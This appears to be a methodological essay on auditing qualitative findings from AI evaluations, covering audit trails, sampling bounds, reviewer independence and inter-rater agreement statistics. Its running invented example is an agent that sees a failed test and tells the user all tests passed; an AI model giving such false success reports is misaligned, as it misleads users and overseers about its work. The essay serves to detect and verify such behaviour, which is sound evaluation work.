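UConn's page on Lincoln and Guba's audit traces the usual list of what belongs in the trail to Halpern (1983). Cutliffe and McKenna, in *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails*, give all six of Halpern's categories, which fit an AI evaluation fairly well:

- Raw data would be the logs.
- Data reduction and analysis products would be the excerpts, labels and summaries.
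- Data reconstruction and synthesis products would be the drafts in which the evaluator combined labels into findings.
- Process notes would cover how the evaluator chose transcripts and who read them.
- Materials relating to intentions and dispositions would include what the evaluator expected to find, and who was paying.
- Instrument development information would be the old codebook versions and the AI judge's prompts.

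Evaluators are probably most likely to skip the notes on their intentions. These notes take a few minutes to write before the reading starts, and a reviewer can use them to check whether an evaluator who found deception had been looking for it.

The trail can be simple. EdTech Books' *audit trail* describes a short chronological index in which researchers list each day's choices and actions along with some of their thoughts, so that an auditor can go from the index to the files. An entry for run 17 might read: "12 May. Had labelled this as carelessness. Changed to deception because the model opened the failed test at message 43. Rechecked runs 4 and 9, found no such call, left them as carelessness." Unlike the final label alone, this entry lets a reviewer see that the evaluator first read the run as carelessness, which passage changed that reading, and that similar runs were checked for the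 same evidence.

Cutliffe and McKenna call the stage of the audit that assesses confirmability problematic. Confirmability is the degree to which findings come from the inquiry and not from the researcher's biases. One difficulty in an AI evaluation is that the evaluator writes the audit trail, and someone who puts the notes together after settling on a finding will tend to leave out the dead ends. Dated versions of the notes make such omissions easier to notice, but they can't show what the evaluator never wrote down.

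The trail should also include a search for contrary cases. Before writing that the model "tends to hide failures", the evaluator should decide what would count as a counterexample, look for some, and record where they looked. Suppose 60 of 200 runs ended with a failed test, and the model told the user about the failure in 51 of those runs and claimed success in the other 9. It gave a false report in 15% of the failed runs, which supports writing that it "sometimes" hides failures, but hardly that it "tends to".

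An evaluator who used software to find the 9 cases should also read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because reading only the flagged transcripts cannot reveal cases the software missed. In their example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. They also advise using striking examples to communicate a result, not as the basis for it.

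### Tying each claim to its source

Annotation for Transparent Inquiry (ATI) is a method from political science that attaches notes to particular passages of a published text. It developed from Andrew Moravcsik's "active citation", which linked citations for contestable claims to an excerpt or summary of the source and an explanation of how it supports the point (Qualitative Data Repository, *A Guide to ATI*). *Annotation for transparent inquiry* (Karcher and Weber, 2019) says an ATI note can contain an excerpt (typically 100 to 150 words), a translation if necessary, an analytic note, a link to the full source and a full citation. The analytic note explains how the researcher produced or analysed the data and how the data support the claim.

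In the invented evaluation, the evaluator would annotate the sentence "In run 17 the model deceived the user about the test results." The excerpt would come from messages 42 to 45. In the analytic note, the evaluator would point out that the user had asked for all 48 tests to pass and that the model had opened the failed test before claiming success, and would explain why they consider a misreading unlikely. The link would lead to the whole transcript.

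The repository tried the method in two workshops in 2018. Reviewers read an article and marked where they wanted more evidence, then read it again with the author's annotations. Many said the notes answered their questions about the choice of method, and they then raised new questions and criticisms. Karcher and Weber consider this a good outcome because the reviewers could concentrate on the arguments. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the repository was testing its own method, the authors suggested their own reviewers, and Karcher and Weber report participants' reactions but not whether reviewers drew the same conclusions from the sources.

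The method also takes a lot of work. Preparing the annotations took about as much time and energy as writing the article. An evaluator working towards a release date will not annotate every sentence, and ATI doesn't require it. Instead, authors publish a "logic of annotation", where they explain which kinds of claims have notes. For an AI evaluation, it would be reasonable to annotate every finding that bears on the release and every finding the evaluators disagreed about. Evaluators should choose before they start, or they may annotate the claims that are easiest to support.

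Workshop participants also found it hard to decide whether material belonged in a note or in the article. Competing interpretations of a word like "deceived" belong in the main text, because a reader who skips the notes would otherwise be too confident.

### Whether observation is ever free of interpretation

Keeping evidence and interpretation apart assumes that an evaluator can say what a passage contains before saying what it means. Many qualitative researchers would object that choosing and describing a passage is already interpretation. Creswell and Miller (2000) argue that researchers' worldviews shape which procedures they choose for checking their work. Those worldviews probably also affect which passages they notice.

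The record for run 17 is open to this objection. The evaluator chose two sentences from 45 messages because a failed test followed by a claim of success looks like a question of honesty. Someone interested in persistence might have chosen the point where the model stopped trying to fix the failure. The wording of an observation can also add interpretation. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* gives an example in which a system requests the same directory three times. Its instructions treat "requests directory listing repeatedly" as a description of the action and "re-examines same ground without advancing" as a name for the behaviour. The second phrase is clearly more interpretive, but the first also contains some interpretation, because "repeatedly" suggests waste and three requests may be sensible if the files changed in between.

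The separation between evidence and interpretation is a matter of degree. "The tool returned '1 failed'" depends on assumptions that nearly every reader shares, while "deceived" depends on several that people dispute. Readers who disagree about the test result can check that line in the record, but those who disagree about deception need an argument about what the model had registered. When someone objects to an observation, the evaluator can move the disputed assumption to a later step, for instance by replacing "repeatedly" with "three times" and arguing separately that the requests were wasteful. Even imperfectly separated steps are useful because they show where a disagreement starts.

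But this reply fails if the evaluator preserved only selected excerpts. A reviewer who receives only messages 42 and 45 will confirm the observation, apply the label, and have no grounds for rejecting the finding, because the passages that could support a rival reading are in messages 1, 31 and 43. The evaluator has let their interpretation determine which evidence was kept. Carefully separating evidence from interpretation in the documentation makes this worse in one respect, because it makes the documentation look rigorous.

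It also works poorly for findings that don't rest on a particular passage. "The model became more evasive as the conversation went on" describes a pattern across hundreds of messages, and any short list of quotations would be chosen to fit it. The evaluator could label every message and report how the labels change over time, or say that the finding is an overall impression.

The steps also cannot expose an assumption that every reader shares. If everyone takes "told the user" to imply that the model knew what it was doing, nobody will object to classing the phrase as an observation. The grounded-theory instructions partly guard against this by requiring labels to come from the log at hand and not from prior knowledge about how AI systems fail, but readers from outside the field may help more.

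### What reporting standards require

Most reporting standards for AI evaluations deal mainly with scores, but some also require developers to explain their conclusions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Five concern interpretation. Under these, developers should connect their conclusions to the evidence, say what results would have changed those conclusions, predict near-term performance, state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

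The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion is especially useful for qualitative work. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous capability. Before reading any transcripts, an evaluator of honesty could likewise commit to using "deceived" only where the model acted on a failure before claiming success.

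STREAM would still not give a reviewer the five steps. A developer can get half credit on the first interpretation criterion by stating its conclusions and how they affected its decisions, without explaining how much each evaluation contributed. The standard requires at least one sample question and answer per evaluation, but not the passages behind each conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues say that it covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can comply by reporting poor reasoning clearly. This is the right priority for an outside reviewer, who can criticise bad reasoning only if the developer reports it.

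Later standards include VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that *Frontier Lag* (2026) presents for academic papers that evaluate AI. Its last item is whether the conclusions agree with the evidence, but this is not one of the three core items. Another standard, the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues, draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions about process, such as commitments made before a run, to linked documents such as preregistrations, arguing that evaluators won't adopt a form that requires information they never published. That is a fair concern, but the field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection.

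*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* comes closest to describing how to document a judgement like "deceived", although it is about AI judges in medicine. It recommends that authors keep the clinicians' original ratings, identify the step that introduced each error, and state for each criterion whether disagreement between clinicians indicates a mistake or a defensible difference. It also recommends reporting whether other defensible labels would change the conclusions. In the invented evaluation, the model falsely reported success in 9 of the 60 runs with a failed test. If a careful reader could attribute 4 of those 9 to misreading, the evaluator should report a deception rate of between 8% and 15% and list the 4 runs.

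## Carrying out the review step by step

An outside review has eight steps: choose the reviewers, list the findings to test, check the package, draw a sample, read and label it, compare the results with the original, adjudicate the disagreements, and give a verdict on each finding. The order matters mainly because a reader who has seen the original conclusions can't forget them. The review therefore needs a coordinator who is not also a reader to study the write-up, prepare the material, and keep the original labels away from the readers.

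### Choosing the reviewers

The number of readers needed depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful reader enough for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded. They want several for subjective features such as tone or harmfulness, because people disagree about these and have biases. Specialised topics often need domain experts.

In the invented program repair example, a programmer can tell whether the model opened the failed test before it claimed success. But someone who reads test logs every day may misjudge how an ordinary user would understand the closing message. Pairing a programmer with a non-specialist covers both questions, though some of their disagreements will then come from their backgrounds rather than the records. Readers of the review need to know who the reviewers were. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI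 evaluation, lists six kinds of context to report: the auditor's identity, scope, methodology, access to resources, integrity of the process and review mechanisms.

Reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may depend on a developer's contracts, hold shares they can't yet sell, or later take a job at a company they assessed.

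The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025 to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so some of the organisations the standard covers helped to write it.

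Under AEF-1, the system's developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and fill in a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, also rules out other significant business with those companies and any payment that depends on the findings.

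Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is one application of the standard. Transluce accepts money from AI developers and their employees, but publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave nothing directly. Transluce holds no equity in developers. Its staff must report potential conflicts, and it recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it. These disclosures help a reader decide how far to trust an evaluation of an Anthropic model, but they don't reduce Transluce's dependence on the donors. The percentages also omit donations from people who had left a company before giving, even if they still held its shares.

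The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He thinks such arrangements produce only the appearance of independence. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

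People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In December 2026, he answered in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but misses people who left last month, recent consultants and people with a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

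He also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer but not by its competitors. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. His other complaints concern relatives and colleagues, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and evaluators who are lenient with a company because they want future access.

The criticism of the employment question is correct, and adding one line to the checklist would fix the problem. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, so the conflict was public even though the checklist didn't cover it. The competitor example is weaker because AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, and Bak-Coleman grants that it's unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control. No checklist can resolve his objection to the structure of the field,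 since an evaluator could disclose everything and still depend on the same donors.

Future access is less of a concern when reviewing saved records, as long as the reviewer has a copy that the developer can't take back.

An outside reviewer must also be independent of the original evaluator, which the quoted AEF-1 questions about developers and competitors don't cover. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. That tie would be relevant if Transluce reviewed METR's work, but it has little to do with a review of a developer's own evaluation. The coordinator should therefore ask each candidate about jobs held or discussed, consulting, funding, shares and close family ties over the past four years with the developer, its competitors and the original evaluator. If nobody suitable is free of ties, two readers with opposite leanings are a reasonable substitute,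 and their agreement would be persuasive.

### Listing the findings and checking the package

The coordinator copies each finding word for word from the write-up and separates it into the observation, the label, the interpretation and any wider claim. Testing every finding prevents accusations that the reviewers chose the weak ones, but a long report may contain dozens. If there are too many to test, the reviewers can test every finding that bears on the release decision and a few of the others, chosen at random.

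The list should be final before anyone reads a transcript. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, has evaluators register their plan in advance and then document and justify any departures, which helps expose selective reporting. Reviewers can report selectively too, since someone who hopes to embarrass the evaluator could drop the findings that hold up. For each finding, the reviewers' plan should state the result that would lead to each verdict.

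Readers then need a question that doesn't suggest the answer. "Did the model deceive the user?" reveals what the evaluator suspected. "What did the model tell the user about its last check, and what had the check shown?" reveals less and still directs readers to the right part of the transcript. A very broad question, such as "How did the model behave?", reveals almost nothing, but readers may then write about something else.

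Next, the coordinator checks that the files are intact and the runs complete, and looks for the evidence behind each listed finding. Without an agreed list of contents, the coordinator will struggle to tell whether a package is incomplete or just small. METR concluded from its 2026 pilot with four AI companies that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

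If a file is missing, the coordinator could end the review, continue without the file, or ask for it. Ending the review wastes the findings that don't depend on that file. Asking is fair when the write-up cites the file and someone forgot to attach it. The request should be in writing, and the reply should contain only the file, because an explanation from the evaluator would mean the review was done with the evaluator's help. The report should mention that the package arrived incomplete, since the next reviewer may not be sent the missing file.

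### Drawing the sample

Reviewers can rarely read everything, so they need to know what a partial reading can establish. Suppose the evaluator reports that the model never gave a false success report, and a reviewer reads 60 transcripts drawn at random and finds none. If a fraction *p* of all transcripts contained the behaviour, the chance of finding none in *n* random transcripts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

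(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 transcripts the limit is 3/60, or 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). With 300 it is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Finding none in 60 still allows for a rate of up to 5%, or nearly 250 false reports in a batch of 5,000 transcripts. This limit assumes that the reader notices every instance. If the reader misses half of them, the limit rises to about 10%.

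The denominator may also be smaller than it looks, because a model can hide a failed test only in a run where a test failed. If that happened in 3 out of 10 runs, a random sample of 60 will include about 18 such runs, and the upper limit on how often the model hides a failure it has encountered rises to about 15%. A reviewer interested in that rate should first find the runs with a failed test, using a simple program to search the tool output, and then draw 60 from those.

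The rule of three does not work for a sample chosen by keyword, because it requires every transcript to have the same chance of being selected. Suppose a reviewer searches the closing messages of 5,000 runs for the word "failed", gets 500 hits, reads 60 of them at random and finds no false success reports. This puts an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of false reports among the 500 hits, but no limit on the rate among the other 4,500 runs. Most false reports would be in those 4,500, because a model that hides a failure writes "all tests pass" and leaves out the word "failed".

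Keyword searches are still useful for finding counterexamples to a claim that the model never does something. Dubois and colleagues suggest other deliberate ways to choose transcripts, such as taking runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, or extra cases from a rare but important category. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for finding problems, but a reviewer who estimates a rate from them has to correct for how they were chosen. Suppose 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, and a reviewer reads 60 of those and 60 others. If the model responds badly in 6 of the crisis conversations and none of the others, the raw rate is 6 in 120, or 5%. Weighting each group by its real share of conversations gives 0.5%.

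For most reviews, the sample should contain every transcript the write-up cites and a random draw from the rest. The coordinator should make the draw from the run list and publish the random seed (the number that lets someone else repeat the draw). If the original evaluator makes the draw, readers have to trust that it was random.

Dubois and colleagues also mention reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This is fine for getting to know the material, but in the program repair it would show the request and the cheerful closing message without the failed test.

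### Reading before and after seeing the conclusions

A reader who doesn't know the original conclusions tests whether someone would reach the same finding from the records unprompted, while a reader who knows them checks whether the cited passages support the finding and whether another explanation fits equally well.

Agreement with the original finding is stronger evidence when it comes from a blind reader, who could not have copied the answer. Someone who has read the write-up can easily accept a plausible argument without looking hard for alternatives. But if the two readers reject the finding, the informed reader's disagreement counts for more, because that reader has seen the best case for it. A blind reader who doesn't report deception may have missed message 43 on page 200.

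The two readings can be done in sequence, though this takes longer. Readers label the sample blind, send their labels to the coordinator, and only then receive the write-up. They can then revise their labels, but they have to cite the passage that led to each change, and the coordinator keeps both sets.

| Blind reading | Informed reading | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The records support the finding without prompting |
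| Disagrees | Agrees | The reader missed a passage, or the write-up was persuasive |
| Agrees | Disagrees | The write-up drew attention to evidence for another explanation, or its reasoning was weak |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | The records don't support the finding, or the reader uses a stricter definition |

To keep readers blind, the coordinator should mix the transcripts in which the evaluator found deception with others. Readers who see only those transcripts will soon guess that something is wrong with each one. Dubois and colleagues recommend presenting samples in random order and hiding both the software's labels and the expected results from readers. A codebook also hints at the findings, since a rule about false success reports suggests that someone found some. Readers who label without it avoid that hint, but they no longer test whether the original rule works. One solution is to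 have two readers use the codebook and another two work without it.

Hiding the developer's name from readers would help when they have strong opinions about the company, but models often identify themselves in transcripts, and removing the name changes the record. The coordinator also cannot hide a finding that has been in the news, so the report should list the readers who already knew about it.

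### Comparing the results and settling disagreements

The comparison should cover each step of the argument, not only the final answer. Two readers may both write "misled", one because of the closing message and the other because of an unrelated remark at message 20. Counting matching labels would treat this as agreement, although the readers found different problems. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa can usefully summarise the labels once the coordinator has checked that the readers are labelling the same thing.

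When readers disagree, they should usually start by showing each other the passages they relied on. If one reader overlooked the failed test, pointing to the line will usually settle it. Disagreements are harder to resolve when both readers have seen the same lines. A majority vote is quick and hard to manipulate, but it hides the minority's reasons and doesn't work with two readers. Discussion can uncover a misunderstanding, although the more senior or more stubborn person may win. Under the Delphi method, which Dubois and colleagues list alongside majority voting, readers see one another's reasons anonymously and revise their answers separately. This reduces social pressure but takes several rounds.

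A small review can manage with a third reader, who sees the passages and both arguments but not the names. If the third reader finds both positions reasonable, the reviewers should stop there and record the disagreement as unsettled. Forcing an answer would hide the disagreement from the people deciding on a release, who ought to know about it. METR was open in this way in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team as well as its overall conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ.

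The original evaluator should take no part in the adjudication but should be able to publish a reply. The coordinator has to keep the labels reviewers assigned before the discussion, because those agreed on afterward always show perfect agreement.

### Giving a verdict and recording the cause

Each finding gets one of four verdicts. The examples below come from the invented evaluation, where a test failed in 60 runs and the model claimed success in 9 of them.

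| Verdict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The reviewers reach the same finding, with the same strength and scope | "In run 17 the model deceived the user": the readers agree that it opened the failed test and then claimed success |
| Reproduced in narrower form | They reach a weaker claim, or one that covers fewer cases | "The model deceived users in 9 runs": they accept 5, and call the other 4 false reports that may have been mistakes |
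| Not supported | The package contains the relevant evidence, and the reviewers agree that it doesn't justify the finding | "The model tends to hide failures": it admitted the failure in 51 of 60 runs |
| Cannot be decided from the package | The reviewers have no adequate basis in the package for accepting or rejecting the finding | "It hides failures more often than the previous model": the package has no runs of the previous model |

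A finding marked "not supported" may still be true. The model may well hide failures in ordinary use, but these records don't show it. Reviewers should also not use the narrower verdict as a polite form of rejection. If they accept only that the model wrote a closing message, the finding has failed.

Redactions can make even a careful evaluator's claims undecidable for an outside reviewer. For its November 2026 assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them on the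 grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. He may be right, but a reviewer with only the public report would still have to mark any estimate that depends on the missing data as undecidable.

Whenever a finding is not fully reproduced, the review should also record why:

- **Missing evidence.** The reader can name a file or passage that would settle the question, and the package doesn't contain it.
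- **Unclear rule.** The readers agree about what happened, but the codebook allows more than one label.
- **Reader's error.** Someone overlooked or misread a passage and changes their answer on seeing it.
- **Real difference of judgement.** The readers have the same passages and understand the rule in the same way, but still disagree about what the behaviour means.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If evidence is missing, records need to be preserved better. If a rule is unclear, the codebook needs to be improved. If the outside reader made an error, the label should be corrected and the error shouldn't count against the finding, but an error by the original evaluator does count. More documentation may not help if the two readers really differ in judgement.

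If a real difference remains, the reviewers should look for wording they all accept. They may disagree about "deceived" but agree on "told the user something false", in which case the finding is reproduced in narrower form. If they find no such wording, they should conclude that the matter can't be decided from the package, and record the cause as a difference of judgement so that readers don't assume a file was missing.

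An evaluator would rather blame a discrepancy on a careless reviewer than on an unclear codebook, and a reviewer who misread a transcript may prefer to call the error a difference of judgement. Each stated cause should therefore come with evidence, such as the name of the missing file, the ambiguous words in the rule or the transcript line the reviewer overlooked.

### How an outsider must adapt the seven steps of log analysis

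Dubois and colleagues published their seven steps in April 2026, mainly for people exploring existing logs. Much of the advice also applies to an outside reviewer, but the reviewer is testing someone else's conclusion.

| Step in Dubois and colleagues | What the outside reviewer does differently |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Takes the purpose from the listed findings |
| 2. Prepare a database of logs | Keeps incomplete runs, and works on a copy |
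| 3. Explore the logs | Leaves exploration to the coordinator, so that the readers stay blind |
| 4. Refine the research question | Fixes the question before reading, and records any later change |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Runs the original scanner first, then a new one, and keeps the results apart |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Uses blind readers' labels on transcripts that nobody used to tune it |
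| 7. Use the results | Gives a verdict and a cause for each finding |

The largest change is that the reviewer settles the question before exploring the transcripts. In UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short guide to the same method, analysts inspect transcripts first and then refine their question into signals they can search for. That order suits discovery, but a reviewer who followed it could drift from "did the model deceive the user?" to a question that is easier to answer from the transcripts.

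Preparing the database also needs more caution. In their worked example on refusals, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts. A run may have stopped early because the agent gave up, so an outsider would want to see the removed runs before accepting the refusal rate.

A scanner is any automatic method of finding patterns in logs, from a keyword search to an AI judge. Rerunning the original scanner tests whether the reported labels came from the stated method. Running a new one tests whether the labels depend on that method. The human readers are still needed in both cases, because an AI judge can make the same mistake every time.

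For validation, a researcher labelled the transcripts directly, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. The scanner matched 99.0% of those labels across four categories. This is good evidence that the scanner could reproduce that researcher's judgments, but not that other people would label the transcripts the same way. After refining the definition of indirect refusal, Dubois and colleagues tested the scanner on the same validation set again. An outsider should use new transcripts for this second test, including some that the scanner didn't flag.

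### Logging every question for the original evaluator

At every step, reviewers will want to ask the original evaluator something. They should write the question down and carry on without an answer, because an answer would help only that reviewer, and the next person to open the package would find the same information missing.

Each entry needs the date, the finding and passage concerned, the question, the answer the reviewer assumed, and whether a different answer could change the verdict. For example, an entry might include "For run 31, the codebook uses the 'latest result of that check'. Does a test run that timed out count as a result? I assumed it does not. If it does, this label changes." The evaluator can then add the missing rule to the next version of the codebook.

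The worked example in Dubois and colleagues would produce at least two entries. They name GPT-5 as the scanner model they validated, but in the next sentence they attribute the score to Sonnet 4. They also say they chose 25% of their dataset for validation and report 400 samples, but 25% of the 1,247 in the dataset is about 312. Both discrepancies may have simple explanations, and the example is meant to teach a method, not to support a release decision. But an outsider repeating the validation would need to know which model to run and which transcripts to use.

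Reviewers should also log small questions, including those they later answer by searching the package. If three reviewers each spend an hour finding the same setting, the evaluator recorded it in the wrong place.

Once the verdicts are final, the coordinator can send the whole list of questions to the original evaluator. If an answer would change a verdict, the report should give both the verdict based on the package alone and the revised one, so readers can tell which findings still depend on the evaluator being there to explain them.

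## Measuring whether reviewers agree

After two readers have labelled the same transcripts separately, the coordinator has to report how closely they agree. Percentage agreement, the share of transcripts to which both readers gave the same label, is misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one reader carefully reads 100 transcripts and flags 10 for false success reports, while another marks all 100 "no" without opening them. The two agree on 90% of the transcripts. Much of what evaluators look for in frontier models is at least this rare, so a high percentage alone is poor evidence that anyone read carefully.

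### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the average agreement the readers would reach if each placed the same number of flags on transcripts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The lazy and careful readers have a kappa of 0, because the careful reader could place the 10 flags anywhere and the two would still agree on the other 90 transcripts.

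Now suppose two careful readers label the 100 transcripts for false success reports, which are rare, and also for unclear explanations, which are common.

| | False success report | Unclear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by each reader | 10 | 50 |
| Flagged by both | 5 | 45 |
| Flagged by only one | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by neither | 85 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
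| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 50% | 90% |

For false success reports, the probability that both readers flag a transcript by chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the probability that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Expected agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For unclear explanations, each probability is 25%, so expected agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

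The last row leaves out the transcripts that neither reader flagged. Each figure is twice the number of transcripts flagged by both readers, divided by the total number of flags. This gives 10/20 for false reports and 90/100 for unclear explanations. When one of these readers flags a false report, there is only a 50% chance that the other flagged it too. This measure is easier to explain than kappa and is usually the one people want for a finding about rare misbehaviour.

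### Whether rarity makes kappa unfair

*High agreement but low kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes the paradox that two readers can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. When almost all the labels are "no", the agreement expected by chance is already high, which leaves little room to improve on it. On this view, a kappa of 0.44 may reflect the rarity of false reports more than the quality of the reading.

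Kappa can be lower when a behaviour is rare, even if the readers are just as accurate. Suppose two readers each label a transcript correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it contains the behaviour, and make their errors independently. If half the transcripts contain the behaviour, the readers agree on 90.5% of all transcripts and kappa is 0.81. If only 5% contain it, they still agree on 90.5%, but kappa drops to 0.45.

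The readers' flags, however, are much less reliable when the behaviour is rare. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contained the behaviour, each reader would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so half of the flags would be mistakes. If half the transcripts contained it, only 1 flag in 20 would be a mistake. A low kappa is therefore an unfair measure of the readers' accuracy, but it is a reasonable warning that the labels may be unreliable. Because the findings depend on those labels, a coordinator shouldn't dismiss a low kappa just because the behaviour is rare.

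The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently, assuming that chance agreement arises only where a reader is guessing. For a yes-or-no label, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of transcripts that the readers flagged. This is 50% when the readers flag half the transcripts and falls towards zero as flags become rare, whereas kappa's expected agreement rises. For the false success reports, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. For the unclear explanations, it is 50%, which gives an AC1 of 0.80, the same as kappa.

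AC1 depends less than kappa on how rare a behaviour is. For the readers who are right 95% of the time, AC1 rises from 0.81 with the common behaviour to 0.89 with the rare one, while kappa falls by almost half. But AC1 is also higher for the false-report labels than for the unclear-explanation labels, although the readers agreed on far fewer of the positive cases. The lazy reader who opened no files gets an AC1 of 0.89. This is a serious defect when the finding is about rare misbehaviour, so any report of AC1 should also give the agreement on positive cases.

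The best protection against a misleading statistic is to publish the four counts: transcripts flagged by both readers, by the first only, by the second only, and by neither. Anyone can then calculate whichever measure they prefer. The counts also show whether the disagreement is lopsided. Suppose one reader flags 10 transcripts and the other flags those same 10 plus 20 more. Kappa is 0.41 and agreement on positive cases is 50%, nearly the same as for the false success reports. But here one reader seems to be applying a broader definition, and a clearer rule might fix that.

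Two readers can also reach the same total while flagging different transcripts. Both readers of the false success reports would give a rate of 10%, but they flagged only 5 transcripts in common. A careful write-up would report that both readers found the behaviour in 5% of transcripts and at least one found it in 15%.

### Severity scales and larger teams

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. This is a problem for severity ratings, where confusing "minor" with "serious" is a smaller disagreement than confusing "harmless" with "serious". Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty according to its size:

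weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average expected penalty)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings, and quadratic weights by the square of that number. Suppose two readers each rate 40 transcripts harmless, 30 minor and 30 serious, and they agree on 80 of the 100. The table compares the results when all 20 disagreements are one step apart and when all 20 are two steps apart.

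| | One step apart | Two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear weights | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.86 | 0.42 |

With linear weights, 20 disagreements of one step give an average penalty of 0.20. Random pairing of the same ratings would give 0.90, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.90, or 0.78. Choosing the weights means judging which mistakes matter, and the coordinator should do this before seeing the labels. If a release decision depends only on whether the behaviour was serious, it's simpler to merge "harmless" and "minor" and calculate ordinary kappa.

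For ratings with many points, researchers often report a correlation, which doesn't measure agreement. If one reader always scores 20 points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers, mostly in economics and social science, with ratings by paid experts for The Unjournal, a platform that commissions and publishes reviews. On overall quality, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average. Its ratings were also 6.4 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, a difference that rank correlation doesn't measure.

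Individual experts' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with each other. The model's ratings had a higher correlation with the experts' average, but an average of several people's ratings is easier to match because it contains less noise than one person's. After Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for this, the model's figure was 0.44, about the same as another expert's. Anyone who tests an AI judge against human readers needs to make the same correction and to know how well the humans agree with each other. The experts' ratings of how open and replicable the papers were had a correlation of −0.03 with each other, so agreement with them on that criterion would mean very little.

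Kappa in its basic form also requires two readers who both label every item. A larger review may have three or four readers who each label part of the sample. Krippendorff's alpha suits such a review because, as Klotzbücher and colleagues explain, it allows for varying numbers of raters, missing data and any type of scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

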